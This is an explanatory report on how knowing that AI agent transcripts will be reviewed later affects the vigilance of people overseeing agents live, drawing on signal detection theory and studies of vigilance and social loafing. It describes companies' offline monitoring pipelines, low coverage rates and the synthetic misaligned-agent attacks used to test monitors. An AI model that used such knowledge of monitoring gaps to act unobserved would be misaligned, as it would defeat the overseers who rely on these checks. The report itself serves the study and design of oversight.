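# How after-the-fact transcript review changes the vigilance of people who oversee AI agents in real time

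## Watching an AI agent live and reading its record later

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions in other software. People can supervise an agent while it works, when there is still time to stop it, or afterwards, by reading the record it leaves. Many organisations do both. The person watching live then knows, or assumes, that somebody will review the same events later, and this may change how well they watch. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from other settings with the same arrangement, such as football, where a referee makes a call knowing that a video official may overturn it.

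### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent differs from other AI systems in that it breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools such as databases and web browsers, and carries out intermediate steps without asking about each one. It also changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or overwriting a file, and adjusts its plan when it sees the results. Tool use is the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. If a chatbot gives bad advice, a person must still act on it, whereas an agent can act on its own bad output directly. The share of an agent's actions that a person must confirm ranges from all to none.

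As the agent works, the software around it stores a transcript of the messages between the agent and its user, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts, each tool call (the exact command or query) and each result. The transcript can cover the agent's work in great detail, but it often records little about what the human overseer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people delegate and exercise oversight. A log may show that someone pressed "approve" without showing whether that person had opened the relevant file.

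A live overseer watches an AI agent while it acts and, depending on the set-up, can approve or refuse a proposed step, pause the agent, or stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles that the word "oversight" tends to blur. The agent either needs the overseer's approval to proceed or proceeds unless the overseer objects. The paper counts only the second role as oversight proper, because a person whose approval the process needs is a working part of it. Here, "live overseer" covers both roles, since people in either can prevent a harmful action. Inattention looks different in each. When approval is required, the work halts if the overseer does nothing, so a distracted overseer lets harm through only by continuing to click "approve". When the agent proceeds by default, a distracted overseer can let harm through by doing nothing.

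### One job, seen twice

In an invented example, a retailer asks an agent to clean up its customer database overnight by merging duplicate records and then deleting accounts that nobody has used since 2021. The agent may read anything but must ask before it makes a change, and an engineer is present to answer its requests.

The agent counts the records, finds about 3,000 duplicates, tries the merge on a test copy and asks permission to run it on the real database. The engineer looks at the test result and approves. An hour and many small approvals later, the agent proposes to delete 12,400 accounts with no login in five years. The request shows only a command and a one-line summary. A column in an earlier query result, further up, shows that 900 of these accounts placed orders this year. Their owners order by telephone instead of logging in. The engineer could scroll up, ask the agent to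 explain, refuse, or pause the job until a colleague is awake, but she approves the request. The agent deletes the accounts and then, with her permission, emails the owners that their accounts are closed.

The next morning, a reviewer reads the transcript. He has no deadline, can search the text, and knows how the job ended. He finds the column of recent orders within minutes. A backup from the previous evening lets him restore the 900 accounts, but he cannot unsend the emails.

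Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* sorts agents' actions by whether they can be undone, and classes deleting data, sending communications and starting financial transactions as irreversible. The backup in the invented case shows that whether an action can be undone depends partly on preparation. A deletion is a nuisance if the organisation has kept a copy of the data. Otherwise, the live overseer was the last person who could have saved it. The report also recommends automated real-time detection, in which a program monitors the agent's behaviour and either halts it or calls a human. Such a program helps the live overseer, but it does not determine how closely she checks what it does not flag.

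### How AI companies read transcripts

AI companies use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and training new models, and they review the transcripts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual process. A separate AI model, the monitor, goes through transcripts and flags suspicious activity. People then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. "Offline" means that the agent has already acted by the time its transcript is reviewed. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this practice.

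Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic offline monitoring of the internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and separate monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. In this kind of review, a program does nearly all the reading, and a human reads only the few cases it flags. The reviewers are looking for misconduct by the agent, and GovAI's description does not mention assessing the employee who let the agent continue. The practice therefore differs from what a live overseer may expect, which is a careful colleague reading through the whole session.

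### Oversight during, after and before the action

Baum and Laux sort corrective oversight by when the human can step in. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors the system in real time and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs daily or weekly and makes changes that affect the system's future behavior. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits on what the system may do before it runs, then revise them based on experience. Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to veto but whose trigger distance a human can set beforehand. In the database case, the rule that the agent must ask before altering data is anticipatory oversight, the engineer's monitoring in the evening is synchronous, and the reviewer's work in the morning is asynchronous.

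Baum and Laux call a review synchronous if it can change decisions before they take effect, regardless of how much time has passed. This includes cases where a company holds back a batch of decisions until someone has gone through them. By the same criterion, a check on a pull request is synchronous if it happens before anyone merges the code, but counts as later review if it happens after the merge, even within a minute.

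In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following a plain case of asynchronous oversight in a university statistics course. Eight tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, long after the students had received their answers. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used the collected feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. Faas and colleagues expect this form of oversight to spread as agents become more autonomous because, unlike live watching, it scales.

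Organisations can also combine these forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers: real-time oversight that halts or overrides single outputs, systemic oversight that looks for patterns and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight that enforces rules and contracts. The argument for layers is that one person catches what another misses. This assumes that the person in the real-time layer works just as hard once the other layers exist.

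### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires both live oversight and records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It does not mention relying too much on a second human check.

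The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk AI systems must allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Its *Article 26* summary states that organisations using these systems must assign competent overseers and keep the logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, set their start at 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already covers. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "agent", and that whether the duties apply depends on what the agent does and to whom. An agent that ranks job applicants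 is high-risk. They list nothing that would make an ordinary coding agent high-risk, and the retailer's database agent would probably fall outside these rules too.

### Repairing an outcome or grading a decision

For the person watching live, the most important difference between later reviews is whether they can still change what happened. In a repairing review, the reviewer can overrule the live overseer's decision or undo its effect, as the reviewer did when he restored the accounts. In a grading review, the reviewer only scores the decision. He notes that the engineer should have refused, but the 900 customers stay deleted. A single review can do both. Baum and Laux's scheme has no obvious place for repair, since in their terms asynchronous oversight acts only on future decisions. But a backup, a refund or a reverted code change can cancel much of an earlier decision's effect, and an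 overseer who knows this has a reason to worry less about a mistake.

Review that repairs errors reduces the harm they do to the company and its customers, while review that grades the overseer makes errors more serious for the overseer. An overseer can err by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by halting a harmless one (a false stop), and the effect of review depends largely on which of these errors the reviewer can see or mend. If a reviewer can restore deleted records but never looks at refused requests, allowing a doubtful deletion is the less harmful mistake. If the reviewer instead marks down every harmful action that got through and ignores needless refusals, the overseer is safest refusing a great deal.

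Reviews also differ in whether they examine the agent, the live overseer or both. Company monitoring, as GovAI describes it, examines the agent. The tutors in the statistics course examined the learning assistant, which had no live overseer. A review can evaluate an overseer's decisions only if the transcript records them in usable detail, and *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds that most logs do not.

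### How much gets read, and how soon

Coverage, the share of transcripts that a person or program examines, varies widely even within one company. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic's offline monitors check all of the internal traffic in some categories and as little as 0.02% in others. People read about 50 complete runs a week.

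Later review catches a harmful action only if (1) the monitor reads the transcript, (2) the monitor flags it and no later filter discards the flag, and (3) the human reviewer recognises the harm. If c, f and h are the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of a catch is c × f × h. With invented but fairly high values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, that chance is 0.36, so review misses nearly two in three harmful actions. Where c is 0.02%, review catches at most one in 5,000, however good the monitor is.

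Outsiders don't know the real values. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful acts that a misaligned AI might commit. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often they get through the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. A live overseer outside the monitoring team may know no more than outsiders do, and her attention depends on what she believes about later review, whether or not she is right.

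The later a review happens, the less damage it can undo. GovAI asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection, which can be months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched its stored transcripts in two stages, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and in August 2026 found an incident from January. A company that had deleted its logs at the AI Act's six-month minimum would have had no transcripts of that incident left to search. In the retailer's case, the backup could still be used after a one-night delay, but it was too late to do anything about the emails.

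### What the live overseer might do

Expecting a later review could affect the person watching live in three ways. The engineer with the deletion request on her screen, knowing that a reviewer will read the record in the morning, may relax. She then skims, never scrolls up, and becomes worse at telling a harmful command from a harmless one. She may instead defer, in which case she sees the 900 recent orders, is unsure what to make of them, and approves the deletion because the reviewer can sort it out. Or she may stay as attentive as before but require stronger or weaker evidence before she refuses. A count of how often she stops the agent would not distinguish these effects, since all three can lower it.

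The rival prediction is that she becomes more careful. She expects to have to explain her approval to someone who will have the whole transcript, so she reads the query result before she answers.

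## Telling apart lost attention, deferral and a changed standard

Suppose the retailer's engineer refused 17% of the agent's requests in the month before the morning review began and 9% in the month after. The engineer could have been paying less attention, deferring to the review or applying a different standard. The agent may also have improved and proposed fewer harmful actions.

An overseer relaxes when she loses attention in a way that makes her worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, whether she reads every request superficially or reads some and approves the rest without reading them. She defers when she gives no verdict of her own on a doubtful case. She shifts her standard when she pays as much attention as before and still reaches a verdict each time, but requires more or less evidence to reach it.

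Deferring to a later reviewer is easy to confuse with requiring stronger proof before refusing an action, because in both cases the overseer allows something she would once have refused. Replacing the reviewer with a backup that automatically restores most lost data would separate the two. The backup gives her good reason to tolerate more risk, so her standard may shift, but she cannot defer to it because it makes no judgments.

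### Two bell curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory measures separately how well an observer can distinguish two things and how readily the observer reacts. Researchers have applied it to baggage screening and the reading of medical scans. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. It also works for people who look for harmful actions.

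The theory assumes that everything the engineer notices about a request adds up to a single number, the strength of the evidence that the request is harmful. Harmful requests usually produce higher numbers than harmless ones. The numbers for each kind follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap because a harmless request can look alarming and a harmful one can look routine. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves divided by their standard deviation, which is the same for both in the basic model. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the engineer can only guess, while at d′ = 2 they overlap only in part.

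She also needs a threshold, the point on the axis above which she intervenes. Harmful actions above the threshold are hits, and harmful actions below it are misses. Harmless actions above it are false stops. Raising the threshold reduces both hits and false stops. She can get more hits and fewer false stops at once only if the curves move apart, which requires her to see more.

Anyone who knows the hit rate and the false-stop rate can calculate both sensitivity (d′) and the threshold. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-stop rate), where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. In its example, an observer reports a signal on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 trials without one. The z-values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is about 1.17. The hit rate alone would be consistent with any d′, given a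 suitable threshold.

### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common harm is and how bad each error is. If the engineer lets an action run, her expected loss is the probability that it is harmful times the loss from a miss. If she stops it, her expected loss is the probability that it is harmless times the loss from a false stop. She should stop the action when letting it run has the larger expected loss.

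To get those probabilities she starts from the odds that any action is harmful and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the harmful curve at the evidence she has seen, divided by the height of the harmless curve. Rearranging gives the rule that Landy derives for an ideal observer, who should intervene when

likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a false stop / cost of a miss].

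If β is the right-hand side, the threshold lies at d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, in standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve.

Suppose that 2% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, that the engineer's d′ is 2, and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false stop. Then β is 49 × 1/50 = 0.98 and the threshold is 0.99. She stops about 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones. She therefore stops any action with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being harmful.

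If she believes the reviewer will repair 80% of the damage, a miss counts for only 10. β rises to 4.9 and the threshold to 1.79, so she now tolerates any risk up to 1 in 11. She stops about 58% of harmful actions and 4% of harmless ones, although she reads just as carefully as before.

Suppose instead that the consequences of each kind of error stay the same but her attention slips, and d′ falls to 1.2. If she uses the best threshold for that lower sensitivity, she stops about 73% of harmful actions and 28% of harmless ones. Lost attention therefore makes her stop fewer harmful actions and more harmless ones, whereas a stricter standard of proof made her stop fewer of both.

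| The engineer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Stops per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads closely, expects no repair | 84% | 16% | about 1,750 |
| reads closely, expects 80% repair | 58% | 4% | about 470 |
| reads everything less closely | 73% | 28% | about 2,890 |
| approves half the requests unread | 42% | 8% | about 870 |

The inattentive engineer in the third row intervenes more often than the attentive one. Misses do a lot of damage and she knows she is bad at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, so she stops many actions to be safe. If she doesn't realise that her attention has slipped and keeps her old threshold of 0.99, she stops 58% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones. The engineer who reads closely and counts on later repair stops the same share of harmful actions, so an employer who tracks only how much harm gets through would confuse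 the two.

The fourth row is harder to classify. An engineer who reads half the requests as closely as ever and clicks "approve" on the rest halves both rates, just as if she had started requiring stronger evidence before stopping a request. The formula gives her a d′ of 1.2 and a threshold of 1.4. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of research on people who watch for rare signals, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that a spell of not looking is hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. A drop in false stops therefore does not rule out that an overseer is paying less attention.

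Real overseers will not follow the rule exactly. Landy reports that when the odds or the payoffs become lopsided, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not as far as they should. An engineer who fully believed in 80% repair would probably end up between 84% and 58%.

### An old quarrel over the same symptom

Observers in vigilance experiments detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and researchers have disagreed about why since 1963. Klein and Feltmate recount that two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory to the problem that year. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers had raised their threshold for reporting a signal, while Mackworth and Taylor found that observers had lost sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found lost sensitivity in a wide range of tasks.

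Recent studies have mostly found that observers become stricter over time rather than less sensitive. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, had 356 people watch for pairs of dots that were unusually far apart, under conditions chosen to wear down sensitivity. Over time the observers set a stricter threshold for reporting a pair and had more lapses, moments when they answered without regard to what was on the screen. The data were decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity while they were paying attention. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline to a change in threshold. But *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that sensitivity fell over 18 minutes as well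 as the threshold rising, and that both changed less in people who received feedback on their performance.

These studies examine the effects of time spent watching, and in none of them did the experimenters tell observers that someone would check their work later. They do show that a drop in detections is poor evidence of reduced attention, and that lapses need to be measured separately. In this report, lapses count as a form of relaxing, even if the overseer is as attentive as ever between them.

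### Cases that strain the definitions

Skimming can be a sensible choice. In the worked example, if a false stop counts as a loss of 1, letting d′ fall from 2 to 1.2 adds an average loss of 0.23 per action when nobody repairs the damage, but only 0.06 when the reviewer repairs 80% of it. If the time and effort of close reading count as a loss of 0.1 per action for the engineer, reading closely is worthwhile only without the reviewer. With him, by her own standards, she should skim and also raise her threshold for stopping an action. She would then stop about 23% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones.

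She is still relaxing, because the definition depends on what happens to her sensitivity, not on her reasons. She has also shifted her standard, and one belief caused both changes. Other researchers also model attention as this kind of choice. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes theories in which people keep weighing a task against other uses of their minds. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) models tennis umpires as choosing both their effort and their threshold. Even if the engineer's choice is rational, it may not be safe for the retailer. If the reviewer repairs nothing, the skimming engineer's errors cost about two and a half times as much as those of an engineer who reads closely and expects no help.

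Another engineer flags a doubtful account deletion "for review" and lets it run. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case as a form of intervention, alongside halting a process or correcting an output. Here it counts as deferral, because the accounts are deleted before anyone has decided whether they should be. If the flag made the agent wait for the reviewer's answer, she would still be passing on the decision, but without the risk of a wrong deletion in the meantime.

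Suppose she refuses only what she would refuse if she expected 80% repair, and flags whatever falls between that threshold and her old one. Of 10,000 actions, she flags about 1,275, of which about 52 are harmful. If her employer counts flags as stops, she stops 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones; if it counts them as approvals, she stops 58% and 4%. Either way, her d′ is 2, so her attention has not suffered. The employer should record flags as a separate answer, because counting them as stops or approvals hides the deferral.

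A third engineer refuses everything to be safe. She has no misses, but all 9,800 harmless actions in 10,000 become false stops, so her errors are about three times as bad overall as those of an attentive colleague. She has shifted to the lowest possible standard for refusing, but we can't infer her attention from this, because she could refuse everything without reading it. The formula fails here too, since z is infinite at 100%. Landy describes a common repair, which adds half a case to each of the four counts. If she refuses 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the repaired formula gives a d′ of about −1.3, as though she were more likely to refuse harmless actions than harmful ones. To find out whether she is reading the requests, an employer would have to ask her which ones she thought were dangerous.

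### Data that separate the three

The engineer's hit and false-stop rates can't separate all the possible causes of the engineer's behaviour. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that two rates are not enough to determine sensitivity, threshold, how often people lapse and how they guess during lapses. Their volunteers played cybersecurity officers who saw four readings of network activity every 1.5 seconds and pressed a key if the readings looked malicious. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, the estimated share of lapses rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. They also became better at judging the readings when they were paying attention. These changes were small and partly cancelled out, so the rates of correct and false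 reports barely moved.

Gyles and colleagues could see these changes because they knew how suspicious each set of readings was. An attentive observer makes most of her errors close to her threshold and few on obvious cases, whereas errors during lapses are equally common in obvious and borderline cases. Researchers can therefore plot the share of actions stopped against the strength of the evidence. The curve is usually S-shaped. A changed threshold moves it sideways, lower sensitivity flattens it, and lapses keep it from reaching 100% even for the most blatant cases. An employer could do the same by planting test requests that range from plainly harmless to plainly destructive. If an engineer approved the deletion of the whole customer database, greater tolerance of risk could not be the only explanation.

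Planted requests would reveal lost attention but wouldn't distinguish deferral from a stricter standard for refusing. If the only buttons are "approve" and "refuse", a deferred case is logged as an approval. A third button for doubtful cases lets the engineer show that she is leaving the decision to someone else. If she keeps approving such cases without using it, a changed standard becomes the more likely explanation, provided that flagging is easy and nobody holds it against her.

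Confidence ratings also help tell the three apart. Suppose the engineer rates each request from 1 (surely harmless) to 5 (surely harmful) before she answers it. If she is paying less attention, her ratings of harmful and harmless requests overlap more than before. If her standard has shifted, her ratings are as accurate as before, but she starts refusing at 4 instead of 3. If she is deferring, her ratings are also as accurate as before, but she lets through the requests she rates 3 with a flag or a note to the reviewer. Without the flag or note, the ratings cannot distinguish deferral from a changed standard. Asking for ratings also changes the job, a problem Klein and Feltmate see throughout laboratory work on vigilance. An engineer who must rate every request has to look at every request, which may reduce the inattention the ratings were meant to detect.

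Response times are weaker evidence. According to Klein and Feltmate, lower sensitivity and a stricter threshold should both slow the detection of a target. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, note that signal detection theory offers no clear interpretation of response times. Extreme values are still useful. If the engineer approves a request one second after a three-page query result appears, she has not read it. A long pause followed by a flag is consistent with deferral, but a telephone call may also have interrupted her.

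### Rare harm and long transcripts

If 2% of requests are harmful, a batch of 1,000 contains 20 harmful ones. The attentive engineer stops about 17 of them and the inattentive one about 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. If harmful requests are so rare that most batches contain none, nobody can calculate a hit rate for those batches.

Rarity alone also changes the standard. With d′ and the original costs unchanged but only one action in 1,000 harmful, the optimal overseer stops 31% of harmful actions and 0.6% of harmless ones. A comparison of overseers with and without later review therefore needs the same rate of harm in both groups. Planting harmful test actions provides more cases but raises that rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an experiment in which observers reported more signals, including more false ones, when signals were more common. The engineer may likewise be more suspicious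 during a test than on an ordinary night.

When false stops are already close to zero, they can't fall much further, and Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that a stricter threshold then looks the same as lost sensitivity. One remedy is to include harmless items that look like targets. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched streams of words for four-legged animals, and some streams included other animals as decoys. Sensitivity seemed to decline over the session when the researchers analysed all the words, but when they compared only the four-legged animals with the decoys, the decline disappeared and the stricter threshold remained. For an AI agent, a suitable decoy would be a deletion command that looks alarming but affects only a test copy.

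The model also assumes that the evidence about an action arrives all at once, as a single number. In a long transcript it arrives in pieces, and the overseer decides how many to read. In Gyles and colleagues' task, someone who used only one of the four readings could reach a d′ of at most 1, while someone who averaged all four could reach 2. Sensitivity therefore depends partly on when a person stops looking. An overseer who expects repairs and needs less certainty before she approves will stop reading sooner, so the change in her standard also reduces her attention and lowers her sensitivity.

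Researchers also can't always tell what to score. The engineer's deletion command looked routine, and so did the query result an hour earlier that listed recent orders, so the harm was visible only when the two were read together. A researcher who scores each request separately would record a miss on the deletion, though the engineer may have read that request carefully and forgotten, or never opened, the earlier result.

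## Paying less attention because another check exists

The argument that a live overseer will relax has four premises: reading an agent's work closely takes effort, a later review reduces how much her own reading adds, she notices this, and she reads less as a result. All four must hold for review to weaken her attention, and some are much more likely to be true than others.

Close reading takes time and tires people, and most overseers have other work waiting. Experiments on monitoring often recreate these competing demands by giving participants other tasks to do while they watch.

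How much a later review lowers the value of the overseer's attention depends on how much damage it repairs. If the reviewer finds and undoes a share q of the damage she lets through, each additional harmful action she stops saves only 1 − q of what it would have saved without him. In the invented figures used earlier, review caught 36% of harmful actions. If the reviewer can undo half the damage from those, q is 0.18 and her attention keeps 82% of its value. Where a company's monitors check 0.02% of transcripts, her attention keeps practically all of its value. A review that only grades her repairs nothing, so q is zero and the review doesn't make her attention less valuable, though the prospect of a grade may affect her in other ways.

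A live overseer's effort depends on what share of problems she believes the later reviewer will catch, which may be far from the real share. Someone who checks work that a partner has already checked can see how good the partner is, but a live overseer learns what the later reviewer catches only if somebody tells her. If she overestimates it, she will reduce her effort by more than the later review makes up for.

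Psychologists have long studied the last premise, that people put in less effort when they see that it matters less, under the name social loafing. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites an explanation that Karau and Williams proposed in a 1993 meta-analysis, that people work on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about something they value. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that the same meta-analysis found more loafing when nobody could evaluate individual contributions, when the task seemed unimportant, when a co-worker performed well, and when group members' contributions duplicated one another.

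Transcript review fits this list fairly well. It duplicates the live overseer's work by design, and the reviewer looks like a strong co-worker because he has more time and knows how the job ended. Some reviews also evaluate the overseer, but where the review examines only the agent, as in the company monitoring that GovAI describes, an overseer could loaf undetected.

### Fading, trusting and loafing

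Attention can also fall for reasons unrelated to a reviewer. The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance over the course of a watch, and it happens to people who watch alone. In automation complacency, people check a system too little because it is usually right. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey use the definition from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which describes complacency as substandard monitoring that can make people worse at detecting malfunctions than if they ran the process by hand. They cite a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh to support the claim that the risk is greatest with highly reliable systems. People learn this carelessness by repeatedly checking and finding nothing wrong, until checking seems like a waste of time.

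The retailer's engineer could suffer from all of these at once. She has been watching for hours, the agent has been right several hundred times in a row, and a colleague will read the transcript in the morning. Only the attention she loses because of the colleague's check counts as an effect of later review. If the company upgraded the agent in the same month it introduced the review, a comparison of the months before and after would mix complacency with loafing. Experimenters separate the two by keeping the length of the watch and the automation's reliability the same for everyone and varying only whether somebody else also checks.

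People do not always become complacent about more reliable automation. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays, which were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They found failures at much the same rate on all the displays, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly. Complacency would have led them to neglect the 95% display and miss more of its failures. They did worse under a heavier workload. When the automation failed to raise an alarm, they also overlooked the error about 2.5 times as often as when it raised a false one.

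This gives a reason to look at an overseer's workload before blaming her trust in the agent or the reviewer. It doesn't rule out complacency, because people who watch several displays at once may not work out which is the most reliable, and an agent that errs once in a thousand actions is far outside the range the experiment covered. The 2.5-fold difference is also relevant, because an agent's harmful action usually sets off no alarm.

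### A partner working at the same time

The clearest evidence of loafing in monitoring comes from a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs to do at once. Participants ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic, changed the coolant in two vessels, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking on two readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the system moved on to the next chamber after a short pause.

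Some participants believed that they alone were responsible for the automated system. The others each met a partner and sat beside them, separated by a partition. The experimenters told these pairs that both partners would supervise the same system but each would do the other two jobs alone, that only the team's result would count, and that both would get credit if either caught an error. Neither partner could see what the other had checked.

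Over 144 chambers and about 48 minutes, participants working alone fully verified 112 diagnoses on average (78%), while those with a partner fully verified 85 (59%). The automation made no errors during the session and behaved identically for both groups, so differences in session length or system reliability can't explain the gap. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with a partner checked slightly less.

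An unverified diagnosis corresponds to a request that the engineer approves without reading. Both are lapses in the previous section's sense, and they count as relaxing. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured how often people checked but not how many errors they let through. The two groups reported feeling similarly motivated and accountable for the task, so their own accounts would not have revealed the difference in how often they checked.

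Two earlier experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013, had found the same drop in checking. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey report that participants in those experiments who thought they had a partner were also more likely to miss automation failures. The earlier experiments could not establish whether a pair still did better than one person, because people working alone already checked nearly everything.

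In the 2016 experiment, at least one member of a pair verified 125 diagnoses on average, against 112 for a person alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. The averages support a slightly weaker claim, that loafing removed about half of the expected benefit. If both partners had kept checking 78% of diagnoses, independently of each other, a pair would have verified about 137, a gain of 25 rather than 13. With 36 participants, the experiment was too small to show whether the observed gain of 13 was real.

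Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two more experiments of this type and added real failures for people to find. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation checked less than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Another group shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback after the experiment. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and these pairs outperformed individuals.

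That last group bears directly on transcript review. All the participants with partners had someone who might catch what they missed, which by the argument above should make their own checking less valuable. The loss disappeared when they expected somebody to look at their individual results afterwards. A reviewer can use a transcript to repair the damage an agent caused and to see who approved it. If accountability counteracts relaxing in this way, the same transcript could lower or raise overseers' vigilance, depending on what they think the reviewer will do with it.

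Some shared tasks do not produce loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people filled gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. They filled as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as they did alone. The only hint of loafing was that people working with the robot tended to report less effort. But filling bags requires visible, continuous work, whereas an overseer can stop reading without leaving any visible sign.

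### A partner who has already checked

Double checks in factories and hospitals usually happen in sequence. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with pairs who inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. As *Lean back or lean in?* summarises the result, second inspectors who found that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

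Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board the student had uncovered and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group received boards on which the robot had supposedly marked the defects in red, and had to look for any it had missed. The robot missed nothing in the first three blocks of 80 images, then missed five defects in the last block.

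People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of the boards and spent the same time searching, falling from about 19 seconds an image at the start to 11 at the end. They also rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. The paper's explanation is that people with the robot kept moving the mouse as before but processed less of what they saw. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots likewise looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

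If that explanation is right, an overseer's activity is an unreliable measure of her attention. The share of requests for which the engineer opened the query result, or the time she spent on it, could stay constant while her sensitivity fell.

The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The difference is about one defect per person, and its z-value of −1.83 is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. People working alone had also encountered defects in every block, whereas those with the robot had gone through 240 images without encountering an unmarked defect. When targets become that rare, a sensible observer requires stronger evidence before reporting one. The study counted the unmarked defects people found but not the marks they placed on sound boards, so it cannot show whether people with the robot saw less or had raised their threshold for reporting defects.

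When review happens afterward, the overseer sees as many of the agent's errors as she would without it, because nobody has removed any before they reach her. The loss of attention that comes from seeing few errors should therefore not carry over to her, though she might still pay less attention because she knows someone else shares the job.

Medicine relies heavily on sequential checks, though the evidence is more about outcomes than attention. In Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Cymek says of radiologists reading mammograms, "If the person knows it's been checked first, they slack off." This also concerns the second reader. Human Reliability, a consultancy on human error, cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer administration errors or less harm than a single check.

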